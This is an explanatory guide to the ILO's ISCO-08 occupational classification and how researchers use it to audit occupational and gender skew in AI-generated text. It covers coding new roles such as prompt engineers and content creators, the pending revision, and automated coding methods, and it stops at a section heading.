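# Using the ISCO-08 classification of occupations to audit what AI systems write about jobs

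## What ISCO-08 is and how it sorts jobs

The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) is a numbered list of the kinds of work people do for a living. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, maintains it. ISCO-08, the 2008 version, is current, though a revision is under way. Its main users are statisticians, who need counts of nurses in different countries, for example, to cover the same work.

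Researchers who study AI systems have borrowed the list for a different purpose. A language model that writes a story about an engineer usually gives the engineer a name and a pronoun, and over thousands of stories such details add up to a picture of who does which work. An *audit* is a systematic test of that picture: a researcher gives a system many prompts of the same form, records what the outputs state or imply about jobs and workers, and counts the results. A count means little until there is something to hold it against. If 80 of 100 fictional engineers are men, that may be close to the real share of men among a country's engineers, and it is far from an even split. The shares that the researcher picks for the comparison are the *reference distribution*, and the difference between them and the shares in the output is the *skew*. (Whether a skew is unfair is a further question, which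 no subtraction settles.)

In this example ISCO-08 can supply the category: engineering professionals, code 214. It cannot supply the percentage of men.

### Purpose and history

The classification has three main purposes, according to *The status of implementation and plans for future revision* (Hunter, 2015), a paper by a senior ILO statistician. It gives countries a common basis for reporting and comparing information about occupations, it is a model for national classifications, and countries without their own classification can use it directly. Occupational lists also have administrative uses, such as matching job seekers with vacancies, planning education, reporting industrial accidents and managing labour migration, according to the ILO's *Report of the International Labour Organization* (2007) to the UN Statistical Commission.

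ISCO has had four versions, each named for a year slightly later than the year it was adopted. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, the ILO's standard-setting meeting in this field, adopted ISCO-58 in 1957, ISCO-68 in 1966 and ISCO-88 in 1987, according to *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)*, a glossary entry from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2003 the conference asked the ILO for an update by late 2007, in time for the round of censuses due from 2010, but left its adoption to a special meeting of experts instead. That meeting adopted ISCO-08 in Geneva on 6 December 2007, and the ILO's Governing Body endorsed it in March 2008.

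The major change to the classification came with ISCO-88, which arranged occupations by the skill they require. For ISCO-08, the ILO kept that model but expanded the groups for computing and health work, reorganised those for managers, and added groups for work that is common in the informal economy.

One complaint about ISCO-88 was that it was very detailed for some technical and manufacturing occupations but much coarser for clerical and service work, where, as the ILO noted, a large percentage of the workers are women. This matters for research into gender because if ten kinds of office work share one code, nobody can tell which of them a gender skew belongs to. The ILO reorganised the clerical and service groups in ISCO-08 partly because of this complaint, though clerical work still has fewer than half as many detailed groups as the crafts.

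### Jobs, occupations and skill

ISCO-08 classifies jobs, not people. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or has to perform, whether for an employer or in self-employment, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. For example, a nurse working the night shift at one hospital has a job, and nursing is the occupation that includes that job and many others like it. One person can belong to several occupations, through a main job, a second job or an earlier one.

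ISCO-08 groups jobs by skill level and skill specialisation, where "skill" means the ability to carry out the tasks of a job. *Skill level* is how complex and varied those tasks are, and *skill specialisation* is what they are about. The Maldives Ministry of Finance, whose national classification follows the same scheme, bases skill level on one or more of three things: the nature of the work, the formal education needed to do it competently, and the amount of on-the-job training or earlier experience needed. It bases specialisation on the field of knowledge, the tools and machinery used, the materials, and the kind of goods or services produced. A carpenter and an electrician have the same skill level but different specialisations.

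There are four skill levels:

- Skill Level 1 covers simple and routine physical or manual tasks, such as cleaning or basic labouring.
- Skill Level 2 usually requires the first stage of secondary education. Some of its occupations require all of secondary school, or a vocational course after it.
- Skill Level 3 covers technical work that usually requires a shorter, practical course of higher education.
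- Skill Level 4 covers work that usually requires a university degree.

These definitions refer to the education the work requires, which may differ from the education the worker has. A physicist who drives a taxi is therefore classified as a driver. ISCO-08 goes further in this direction than its predecessor, ISCO-88, because the ILO now gives the nature of the work more weight than schooling. This removed the need for the parallel groups that ISCO-88 sometimes had in different parts of the list for the same occupation, when some countries trained people for it at university and others did not.

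### Reading a code

The ILO used mainly skill level to form ten major groups, and mainly specialisation to divide them further, into 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups. Each step down adds a digit. The code 2211 reads like this:

- 2 is the major group of professionals, at Skill Level 4.
- 22 is the sub-major group of health professionals.
- 221 is the minor group of medical doctors.
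- 2211 is the unit group of generalist medical practitioners, which is where a family doctor belongs.

Specialist doctors are coded 2212, next to generalist doctors at 2211. Each code begins with the codes of the broader groups it belongs to, so a researcher who has coded job titles to four digits can count them again at any broader level by dropping digits from the end. Where a minor group has no subdivisions, the fourth digit is a zero, as in 1120, managing directors and chief executives. A final 9 usually marks a residual group for jobs that fit none of the named groups beside it.

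The same field of work can appear in more than one major group. Nursing professionals are coded 2221, while nursing and midwifery associate professionals are in minor group 322, one skill level lower. Computing is split in the same way between 25 and 35. Someone who wants to find every health worker in a set of texts therefore has to collect codes from several major groups.

### The ten major groups

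The table combines the skill levels in Hunter's paper with the numbers of groups in *Definitions of major groups, sub-major groups, minor groups and unit groups*, a page from ANC, Romania's national authority for qualifications.

| Code | Major group | Skill level | Sub-major groups | Minor groups | Unit groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managers | 3 and 4 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | Professionals | 4 | 6 | 27 | 92 |
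| 3 | Technicians and associate professionals | 3 | 5 | 20 | 84 |
| 4 | Clerical support workers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 29 |
| 5 | Service and sales workers | 2 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| 6 | Skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers | 2 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | Craft and related trades workers | 2 | 5 | 14 | 66 |
| 8 | Plant and machine operators, and assemblers | 2 | 3 | 14 | 40 |
| 9 | Elementary occupations | 1 | 6 | 11 | 33 |
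| 0 | Armed forces occupations | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Total | | 43 | 130 | 436 |

Managers and the armed forces each have more than one skill level because the level varies between their sub-major groups. In the armed forces, it depends on rank. Commissioned officers are at Skill Level 4, and ordinary soldiers, including conscripts, are at Skill Level 1.

Five major groups, which contain 193 of the 436 unit groups, are all at Skill Level 2, so the first digit can't be read as a ranking by status from managers at the top to elementary occupations at the bottom. Hunter reports complaints that this level is too broad. It includes trades that require long vocational training and work that requires basic literacy and a short induction, sometimes within the same unit group. For example, tyre fitters share code 7231 with fully trained motor mechanics. Hunter concludes that this limits the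 use of the classification for studying income or socio-economic status.

The number of unit groups in a category also doesn't show how many people work in it. Professionals and technicians fill 176 unit groups, or 40% of the list. *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026), a table from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), shows that they made up about 20% of employed people in Japan in 2024. Clerical workers made up 21%, but fill only 7% of the unit groups. An audit that draws unit groups at random and writes one prompt for each will therefore include many professionals and few office clerks. That may be acceptable, but an average over those prompts will weight occupations by their share of unit groups rather than their share of workers.

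### Which activities have a code

ISCO-08 covers work for pay or profit, including self-employment. It sorts jobs by the work done, so owning a business does not by itself make someone a manager. A person who runs a small café is classified under waiters, bartenders, cooks or chefs, depending on which tasks take up most of the work. The operator of a small guest house is classified under domestic housekeepers (5152). Job titles are an unreliable guide. "Hotel manager" can mean the head of a large establishment with several layers of managers or someone who looks after a fairly small one, and Hunter sees no easy way to separate the two.

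ISCO-08 puts members of the armed forces in major group 0 and sorts them by rank, even when they do much the same work as civilians. An army doctor commissioned as an officer can therefore have a code that doesn't indicate medical work. Civilian employees of a defence ministry are outside the group, according to Open Risk Manual's *ISCO SubMajor Group 01 Commissioned Armed Forces Officers*, and are coded by occupation. National practice varies, partly because many countries cannot collect information on what individual soldiers do.

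ISCO-08 has no codes for student, retiree or unpaid homemaker because these are statuses, not occupations. A paid housekeeper has an occupation in ISCO-08, but a homemaker who does the same cooking and cleaning for the family does not. Audits often encounter these statuses. If a model describes more women than men as staying at home, the finding is worth recording, but the researcher has to count it in a category from outside ISCO-08.

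Subsistence work is the main exception to the rule of pay or profit. Sub-major group 63 covers people who farm, fish, hunt or gather mostly to feed their own households. In 2013 the labour statisticians' conference restricted the term "employment" to work for pay or profit and made production for one's own use a separate form of work. Hunter describes the option of deleting group 63 because of this change, but ISCO-08 still contains it.

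### Where the figures on workers come from

ISCO-08 gives each group a code, a title and a definition, but no figures for the sex, age or ethnicity of the people who do the work. Those figures come from censuses and labour force surveys, which collect people's descriptions of their work along with their sex and age. Statistical staff assign an occupation code to each description, and the statistical office can then publish, for example, the number of women in each group.

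Public data vary in detail. The ILO's database, ILOSTAT, has survey figures on employment by sex and occupation going back to 1969, according to the catalogue entry for the ILO's *Employment by Sex and Occupation*. The ILO also has a modelled series, *Employment by sex and occupation* (2023), with yearly figures by country from 1991 to 2022. In the modelled series, the ILO estimates values where a country has no usable survey, so a figure for a particular country and year may not be based on interviews held there that year.

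For the European Union, Eurostat's *Employed persons by detailed occupation (ISCO-08 two digit level)* covers 2011 to 2025. It stops at sub-major groups, the two-digit level. Its age bands are wide and overlap (such as 15 to 64 and 20 to 64), so they cannot be used to check whether a model portrays nurses as too young.

Two-digit ISCO-08 groups are often too broad for an audit. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model portrays too many surgeons as men, and the best available figure is the share of men among health professionals, group 22. That group includes doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses and midwives. If most of the nurses are women, the group's figure mainly reflects the nurses and is a poor estimate for surgeons. Some national statistical offices publish finer tables or let researchers work with the survey records. Figures on ethnicity are harder to find because countries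 define ethnic groups differently and some don't ask about them.

Another difficulty is that a table can have ISCO-08 headings and still contain somewhat different groups of people. In Japan, about 200,000 of the 1.23 million managers in 2024 were women (16%), but these figures come from a survey that uses a national classification. JILPT fitted the results to ISCO-08 for convenience, and the match is loose. Professionals and technicians share one row, and construction workers as a whole are in major group 9, although ISCO-08 puts carpenters and other building trades in major group 7.

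### Related lists: ESCO, SOC and O*NET

Audits also draw on three other lists, one of which is the European Commission's ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), an extension of ISCO-08. ISCO-08 forms ESCO's top four levels, and the Commission's own, more detailed occupations begin at the fifth. ESCO's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* explains that each ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one ISCO unit group and can be no broader than that group. A researcher can therefore take specific titles from ESCO for the prompts and add up the results by ISCO-08 group without counting anything twice. The drawback is ESCO's European slant. It has no occupations under a few ISCO-08 groups, such as water and firewood collectors, because that work plays no part in the EU's economy.

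United States federal agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). It has its own structure and six-digit codes (registered nurses are 29-1141), and the 2018 version has 867 detailed occupations, about twice as many as ISCO-08 has unit groups. The SOC is useful for audits because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly shares of women and of Black, Asian and Hispanic workers for several hundred occupations, using codes derived from it. To use those shares with ISCO-08 codes, a researcher needs a crosswalk, a table that links the codes of the two lists.

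The US Department of Labor sponsors the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database that builds on the SOC, splits some of its occupations further, and describes the tasks, skills, tools and usual education for each. These descriptions are good material for prompts. Instead of the title "nurse", for example, a researcher can give a model a list of what nurses do and see what kind of person it writes about. Like ISCO-08, O*NET describes the work rather than the people who do it, so demographic figures have to come from elsewhere.

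### What an audit can use ISCO-08 for

The most basic use of ISCO-08 in an audit is to decide which titles count as occupations. A model asked for a thousand fictional characters will produce nurses and plumbers, but also students, widows, heroes and dreamers. Under ISCO-08, a title counts if it names a job that belongs in one of the unit groups. The classification is public, and the researcher set none of its boundaries with the results in view. A second researcher can apply the same rule to the same texts and check the outcome. Newer titles such as "prompt engineer" are harder to judge because they have no unit group of their own.

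ISCO-08 also lets researchers group job titles. Models write "GP", "family doctor", "paediatrician" and "surgeon", and each title alone may be too rare to support a percentage. Grouping them under code 221 gives a usable count. The level of grouping can change the finding. Suppose a model writes about 50 doctors, 40 of them men, and 50 nurses, 10 of them men. Three-digit codes separate the doctors, who are 80% men, from the nurses, who are 20% men, but the two-digit code combines them into 100 health professionals, half of them men, which hides the difference.

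ISCO-08 also supplies the categories for comparing a model's output with the workforce. If a researcher has coded the output to ISCO-08 and a statistical office has coded its survey the same way, the two sets of shares have the same headings, and the researcher can subtract one from the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 managers in a model's stories are women. The model over-represents women by 24 percentage points compared with Japan's labour force survey, in which 16% of managers are women, and under-represents them by 10 points compared with an even split. ISCO-08 supplies the heading "managers" in both comparisons, but the researcher chooses which reference to use.

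## Jobs that have no category of their own: prompt engineers and content creators

The ILO designed ISCO-08 so that every job in the world fits into one of its 436 unit groups, as Badre (2022), a senior statistician there, explained in *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)*. But many jobs have no category of their own, and some end up in a residual group, which has "not elsewhere classified" in its title.

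Prompt engineers write and refine the instructions that steer a language model. Content creators make videos, posts or podcasts for an online audience. ISCO-08 has a code for any particular job of either kind, but no category for either kind as a whole. Most prompt engineers fall into one or two groups with other software workers, while content creators are spread across half a dozen groups that have little in common.

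### Where a prompt engineer goes

Minor group 251, software and applications developers and analysts, is the natural place to start classifying prompt engineers. Its members plan, design, write, test and improve IT systems to meet specific requirements, according to Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Minor Group 251 Software And Applications Developers And Analysts*. Someone who writes a prompt for a company's chatbot, tries it on a hundred customer questions and then rewrites it is doing several of these things, so 251 is a fairly safe choice for the first three digits of the code.

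A prompt engineer who spends most of the day checking a chatbot's answers is harder to classify. Group 251 has four named unit groups: systems analysts (2511), software developers (2512), web and multimedia developers (2513) and applications programmers (2514). It also has a residual group, 2519, and the ILO's example of work that belongs there is quality assurance, including software testing. The tasks in Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 2519 Software And Applications Developers And Analysts* include drawing up test plans, setting up the systems for a test, and checking that programs do what users need. These tasks fairly describe this prompt engineer's work.

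A residual group is correct only when no named group fits, and 2512, software developers, is a strong candidate. World of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 2512 to ESCO Occupations* defines software developers as people who work out what an application has to do, then design, build, test and maintain it. A prompt engineer who writes Python code around a model and maintains the resulting product belongs in 2512, despite the newer job title.

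It can be hard to choose between two codes for a prompt engineer. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025), a study of job postings, gives the example of a "Senior Prompt Engineer" job that the UK's AI Safety Institute advertised in July 2024. The job involved finding out what advanced AI systems can do and improving agent scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through several steps. Building scaffolds is software development (2512), while testing what a system can do is closer to 2519. The right code depends on which task takes more of the worker's time.

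Computing has another residual group, 2529, titled "Database and network professionals not elsewhere classified" in *ISCO codes*, a list from Luxembourg's social security centre (CCSS). Prompt engineers don't normally design databases or run networks, so this code is usually wrong for them. One arguable exception is a person whose job is to attack chatbots with hostile prompts to find weaknesses before someone else does. That is security work, and the ILO's example for 2529 is the computer security specialist.

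A coder who has only the words "prompt engineer" can stop at three digits, since 2512 and 2519 both begin with 251.

### Where a content creator goes

Content creators offer no such shortcut. Six unit groups are plausible, and the choice depends on what the person mainly does:

| Main work | Unit group |
|---|---|
| Plans and runs promotional campaigns, for example on a cosmetics firm's social media accounts | 2431 Advertising and marketing professionals |
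| Writes scripts, essays or stories | 2641 Authors and related writers |
| Investigates and reports news | 2642 Journalists |
| Directs and produces films or series | 2654 Film, stage and related directors and producers |
| Hosts a show, introduces guests and interviews them | 2656 Announcers on radio, television and other media |
| Performs comedy, magic or stunts | 2659 Creative and performing artists not elsewhere classified |

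Some of these groups fit online work surprisingly well for a list from 2007. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 2642 Journalists* lists reporting and commenting on the news for "webcast media" among the tasks of journalists, so a person who investigates local politics and publishes the results on YouTube is a journalist. *2656-Announcers on radio, television and other media* describes announcers as people who interview guests and introduce performers on radio, on television and in "other media", so the group can include podcast hosts.

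A creator belongs under directors and producers (2654) if directing and producing are the main work, as in a series of documentaries about other people. Someone who talks to a webcam for six hours and edits for one is closer to 2656. Nearly everyone with a channel of their own is also its producer, so 2654 is easy to choose by default. *265-Creative and performing artists*, a description of the minor group, lists taking creative, financial and organisational responsibility for a production among the tasks, though the productions it mentions are television programmes, films and stage presentations.

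Income from sponsors doesn't make a comedian an advertising and marketing professional (2431), just as owning a café doesn't make a cook a manager. The category is still tempting because sponsors pay many creators.

The residual group, 2659, is for performers, and the ILO's examples are clowns, magicians and acrobats. A coder who puts every content creator there because the title is new has misread the group. Some content creators may also fall outside the six groups. World of Taxonomy's *2642 Journalists* lists photojournalists (3431) and camera operators (3521) as related jobs. Both are in major group 3, so a creator whose work is mostly photography or filming may not be a professional in the ISCO-08 sense.

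All this assumes that the coder knows the tasks, which AI text often leaves out. For example, a model may write that Maya, 27, is a content creator without describing what she does. Dropping digits until the candidate codes agree gave 251 for the prompt engineer, but for Maya it leaves only 2, the code for all professionals, including surgeons, judges and physicists.

It may be unclear whether Maya has an occupation. ISCO-08 has no code for an unpaid hobby, and a story may not include whether the channel earns money.

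### What an audit loses

An audit can still count prompt engineers in AI text, but it can no longer compare them with real prompt engineers. In an invented example, a residual group contains 100,000 people, 20% of them women, and 4,000 of these people are prompt engineers, 45% of them women. A model that writes prompt engineers as women 45% of the time matches the real share. But a researcher who has only the published figure for the whole group would conclude that the model over-represents women by 25 percentage points.

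The same figure can also hide a real skew. A model that portrays 20% of prompt engineers as women matches the published figure but under-represents women by 25 points.

The group's figure is so uninformative about prompt engineers because they make up only 4% of the group. Of the other 96,000 people, 18,200 (19%) are women. The published share of women in the whole group would be 18.2% if every prompt engineer were a man and 22.2% if every one were a woman, a difference of four points.

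More generally, let *w* be the role's share of the group, *p* the share of women in the role and *q* the share of women in the rest of the group. An accurate model then appears skewed by (1 − *w*)(*p* − *q*), which here is 0.96 × (45 − 19), or about 25 percentage points. The error is small if the role makes up most of its group, or if the share of women in the role is close to that in the rest of the group. Researchers usually don't have the data to check either condition for a new role.

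There is little reason to expect the jobs in 2519 to resemble one another. World of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 2519 to ESCO Occupations* lists usability testers, a data quality specialist and an ICT audit manager, among others. The mix of these jobs in a model's stories may also differ from the mix in the workforce. If nearly everyone in 2519 is a prompt engineer in the stories but a tester in a workforce survey, the difference between the model's percentage and the survey's partly reflects the mix of jobs.

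For content creators, the choice of ISCO-08 code can reverse the finding. Suppose women are 60% of advertising and marketing professionals (2431) and 35% of directors and producers (2654). A model that makes half of its content creators women under-represents women by 10 percentage points if the researcher uses 2431, but over-represents them by 15 points if the researcher uses 2654.

The safest course is to report the count under the job title and leave out the subtraction, unless another source describes the people who do that job. Dropping new titles would be a pity, because models can misjudge them too, as GPT-4 has done with new digital occupations.

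A new category would not always produce a usable figure either. Labour force surveys are samples, and a survey of one worker in 500 would include only about eight of the 4,000 prompt engineers, too few for a reliable percentage.

### Whether prompt engineering is an occupation

The case for a new category is stronger if the role is common, distinct and likely to last. Two studies of job postings provide evidence on these criteria, but they support somewhat different conclusions.

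Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, collected 84,988 English-language job postings from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. A program represented each job description as a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lay close together, and then looked for dense clusters of at least 30 postings. In each quarter, between 13% and 16% of postings belonged to no cluster. Rawat searched these postings, which analysts usually discard, for small sets of similar ones and found 412, 87 of which later grew into stable clusters.

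To predict which sets would grow, Rawat scored them on features such as how similar the postings were, how fast their number was rising and whether postings on different job sites required the same skills. Prompt engineer had the highest score in the third quarter of 2024, with 118 postings, and formed a stable cluster by early 2025.

Rawat also searched O*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026. None of the 20 results described the role, and the first was a residual category for entertainers and performers. The nearest match by title, "Computer Occupations, All Other", is also residual. So O*NET covers prompt engineers only in that it can assign them a code. The search tests only the US list, and whether ISCO-08 covers the role depends on its own unit groups. The search is also a weaker measure of novelty than it seems because, as Rawat concedes, the residual computer category gives almost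 any technology role the maximum score for being missing from O*NET, even if existing codes partly fit it.

Vu and Oppenlaender are more sceptical. On 7 April 2025, they collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries for five exact job titles: prompt engineer, data analyst, data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. After they removed duplicates, 72 of the 20,662 postings, or about 0.3%, were for prompt engineers. (Their counts for the separate titles add up to 22,608, but the share is still about 0.3% with that total.) Prompt engineers would be a far smaller share of the whole job market, because the sample covers only five data and AI titles.

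Vu and Oppenlaender then had a language model extract the required skills from each posting and grouped similar skills. They conclude that prompt engineers have a distinct profile, partly because a group of skills labelled "Agile & Testing" makes up 18.7% of the technical skills in prompt engineer postings, against 8.5% for data analysts, the next highest. The most frequent skill in that group is "prompt engineering", with 47 mentions, while A/B testing has three. So the profile is distinct partly because postings for prompt engineers ask for prompt engineering, and the group's large share is weak evidence for coding the job to 2519, which includes software testers.

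Their significance test is also not decisive, because it compares all five roles at once, and differences among the four large ones could produce the result even without the 72 prompt engineer postings. The details of the profile are more convincing. Prompt engineer postings often mention language models and Python but hardly ever mention the data pipelines that data engineers work on.

Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a distinct skill, useful in many professions, but not a profession of its own. They chose April 2025 as a favourable moment because people still wrote most prompts by hand. They expect demand to have fallen since then because AI agents have begun to write and refine prompts. Neither study has postings late enough to test this forecast. Rawat's main collection stops in 2024, although the O*NET search is from 2026.

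ISCO-08 defines an occupation by the similarity of its jobs and sets no minimum number of workers. Prompt engineer could therefore count as an occupation and still be a poor candidate for a unit group. On present evidence, it seems right to wait before creating one. If writing prompts is a skill that is spreading through other jobs, it may make more sense to ask about it separately from occupation. *Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a similar approach, in which countries would add questions on AI and skills to their labour force surveys, alongside ISCO-08.

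### Why the list changes slowly

Since 1968 the ILO has revised ISCO about every 20 years. Statisticians have reasons for this pace, though it looks slow for a list that has to cope with technology. *Options and Possibilities for the Future Revision of the International Standard Classification* (Hunter, 2017) describes how the International Conference of Labour Statisticians discussed those reasons in 2013. The ILO had offered a choice between a minor update within one to two years and a wider review that would finish after 2018.

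Some delegates wanted the quick update because the economy and technology had already changed since ISCO-08. Many others thought frequent revision was too burdensome. Each change takes money and staff, and it can cause a break in series, meaning that figures from before and after the change no longer describe the same group. Countries also have to update their national lists, which requires many agencies to agree. There was also concern that minor changes tend to grow. Some countries had not yet adopted ISCO-08, and even in 2023, 10 of the 125 countries in an ILO survey were using an earlier version of ISCO or a national list aligned with one.

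Job titles are also less durable than they look, and the failed cases in Rawat's study are good evidence. "AI Content Moderator" postings rose quickly, then collapsed within one or two quarters. "AI Solutions Architect" scored well, but almost all the postings came from one large cloud company. Two other sets of postings used many new terms but described work that machine learning engineers already did. Of the high-scoring sets, 19% never became stable clusters during the study. A statistical office that had given each of these a code would now have several nearly empty categories.

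Waiting, however, leaves known gaps unfilled. Hunter's 2017 list of problems that a minor update might fix already included social media and online content. If the next version arrives in 2028, that gap will have been documented for 11 years.

As a compromise, the ILO now plans to make targeted updates between major revisions, as Badre (2023) describes in *Overview of the progress of work in revising ISCO-08*. The ILO would add new unit groups, the most detailed level of the classification, and number each version, but leave the broader groups unchanged until the next full revision. Badre's example is a new unit group for data scientists, alongside mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians.

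A new unit group would work well for prompt engineers. If they all came out of 2519, adding the new group to what remained of 2519 would restore the old series. Even if some came out of 2512, the total for 251 would stay the same. Content creators are harder to accommodate. A single group for them would draw people from at least six unit groups in two sub-major groups, and no simple addition would restore the old figures. It would also conflict with how the list groups jobs, by giving a comedian and a reporter the same code because both publish online.

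### The revision due in 2028

In 2018, the labour statisticians' conference gave the ILO a mandate to revise ISCO-08 in time for the 2030 censuses. UN experts had recommended a technical working group in 2015, but the ILO lacked the resources to set one up. It established the group in June 2021, with representatives of governments, workers and employers, and separate teams for the structure, the group descriptions and the modernisation of the list.

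Much of the work responds to users' complaints about how ISCO-08 measures and applies skill. Under the 2023 proposals, experience and responsibility would be separate requirements alongside formal education. The ILO also proposes moving vocational courses taken after secondary school, but below higher education, from Skill Level 2 to Skill Level 3. That would narrow the overly broad second level and could move some skilled trades up to the third.

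The proposals for particular occupations matter more to audits. Those that Badre lists include a separate category for surgeons, which would help auditors avoid judging what a model writes about surgeons by a figure for all health professionals. The review also covers new occupations in computing, e-commerce and social media. The ILO also proposes that countries could use ISCO to code all forms of work, paid or unpaid, when they need to. The hobbyist with an unpaid video channel might then have a code, though the channel would not count as a job in employment statistics.

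The new structure is late. The 2023 timetable scheduled it for the years up to 2025. In December 2025, the UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025) described significant progress but scheduled further work on the structure for 2026 and 2027. The ILO plans to present the result to the labour statisticians' conference in 2028. Until the structure is settled, we can't know whether prompt engineers or content creators will have their own group.

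Even then, figures will take time to appear. The European Union began using ISCO-08 in all its relevant surveys in 2011, about three years after the classification was adopted. With a similar delay, the first broad set of European figures under the new version would appear in about 2031.

### How national lists add jobs

Some countries recognise new jobs faster. In September 2026, China recognised 11 new occupations and 23 specialties under existing occupations, and revised six existing entries, according to People's Daily Online's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). The two levels are useful because a partly new job can become a specialty without becoming an occupation.

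China's new occupations include digital twin engineers, sports data analysts and incense artisans, as Li (2026) reports in *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions*. The country now counts 113 digital occupations. The ministry in charge wants to write professional standards for the new entries and expand training, so official recognition there is partly a tool of labour policy. Recognising a job early can make sense for training, even when the job has too few workers for reliable statistics.

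Australia also updates often. Its current list dates from 2024, and the next version is due in March 2027. The statistical office held two rounds of consultation, then published a draft and took comments on it from 17 August to 18 September 2026. ABS's *Consultation draft* (2026) adds entries for occupations that had no separate entry before, and gives some existing ones new titles and task descriptions.

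Singapore's current list also dates from 2024. It adds a fifth digit to the four in ISCO-08, so statisticians there can create a detailed occupation without changing the unit group above it. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower has also worked with the ILO on a pilot that used job advertisements and AI to keep ISCO up to date.

The United States revises its classification at a pace closer to the ILO's. Its current Standard Occupational Classification is from 2018, and the next is due in 2028. According to BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025), the committee in charge was still reviewing public comments and doing its own research in September 2025, and had not yet sent its recommendations to the White House budget office, which publishes them.

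A national category is useful for an audit only if someone also publishes the number of women and men in it. A researcher who converts a national figure to ISCO-08 may lose the occupational detail, because a crosswalk can map the new occupation back to a residual group.

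## Assigning ISCO-08 codes to the jobs in AI text

Each job in the text needs an ISCO-08 code before an audit can count jobs by group. Assigning these codes is called *occupational coding*, and statistical offices have long done it by hand with survey answers. In an audit of ten thousand stories, a program normally does most of the coding. Even good programs get many four-digit codes wrong, and some give different results for masculine and feminine job titles, which is a problem when the audit measures gender.

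### From a sentence to a code

Suppose a model writes, "Amina keeps the books for a furniture shop, and she loves the quiet." The first step is to find the job. A program that searches for job titles will miss this one, because the sentence describes the work without naming it. The same program may also find jobs that aren't there, such as a character whose surname is Baker. (GAMBIT, a set of translation experiments, has a filter against false mentions.)

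The next step is to read the context, meaning whatever the text contains about tasks, employer and product. Amina could be an accountant (2411), an accounting associate professional (3313) or an accounting clerk (4311). These codes are in three different major groups, and only details of the work can decide between them. Irrelevant text, however, makes coding harder. *LLM4Jobs* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2023) tested a coder on 100 real job advertisements. In one version of the system, four-digit accuracy rose from 23% to 43% when a language model first summarised each advertisement's duties. For Amina, "keeps the books for a furniture shop" is enough to choose a code. Her name and the word "she" don't help and can influence the code, so it is safer to remove them.

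The program then compares this description with the official definitions and retrieves the closest groups, usually between five and thirty. A language model reads their definitions and chooses one. It should also be allowed to give a code with fewer digits, or no code. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Twitter users, the model assigned US occupation codes to profile descriptions and could answer "NA" if a description had too little information.

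Finally, people check a sample. Two of the study's researchers checked 200 random users, deciding first whether the profile revealed an occupation and then whether the model's code was reasonable. They could identify an occupation for only 66 users, and the reported accuracy for the second step was 90.9%. "Reasonable" is a lenient test, though, since three codes would look reasonable for Amina. In a stricter check, people choose a code before they see the program's.

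### Look-up, similarity and choice

The simplest coder is a table that links job titles to codes. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a variant in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* for 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements. Most of these carry a category from the recruitment site, so a language model codes each of the few thousand categories once, and every advertisement in a category gets that code. An audit can similarly code each distinct title once and reuse the result, so "nurse" always gets the same code, whoever the nurse is. But a table ignores context, so it can't distinguish a hotel manager with 300 staff from one with three.

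A second method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes an embedding for the job and one for each group's definition, then ranks the groups by how close their embeddings are to the job's. This works for titles that no table contains, but it can match jobs that are described in similar words and involve different work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a "health-checkup client manager", a sales job that embeddings placed next to clinical-laboratory physicians.

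Residual groups are particularly hard to match using embeddings because their definitions contain few distinctive words. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that the correct residual group was often missing from their 20 retrieved candidates. They now always add the residual group most similar to the answer. An audit of text likely to mention prompt engineers needs the same fix, because otherwise their residual group, 2519, may never be among the candidates.

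The third method is to ask a language model for the code, but relying on its memory is risky. Chen and colleagues found that six frontier models gave wrong or invented codes for 80% to 100% of job titles. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) reports a much better result for GPT-4o, which averaged 92% on tasks that involved recalling or recognising codes and titles from O*NET's version of the US classification. The results probably differ because Achananuparp and Lim asked about official titles, such as "Data Scientists", while Chen and colleagues used titles from real advertisements, full of slogans and perks. Job titles in AI-written stories probably fall somewhere between the two.

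A researcher can put the whole list of groups in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Chen and colleagues rejected this because it would cost about 9.7 million yuan per 100 million titles. At that rate, though, coding 10,000 titles for an audit would cost less than 1,000 yuan.

Many recent systems combine embeddings with a language model. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes one that retrieves 30 candidate groups, then uses a language model to cut them to five and choose one. It repeats the last two steps five times and takes the majority answer. The correct code was among the 30 candidates for 87.8% of jobs, among the five for 69.4%, and the final choice for 42.6%. Out of 100 jobs, then, the system missed the right code for about 12 at retrieval, 18 more at the shortlist and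 27 more at the final choice, and a better language model could not recover the 12 missed at retrieval.

### How accurate the coders are

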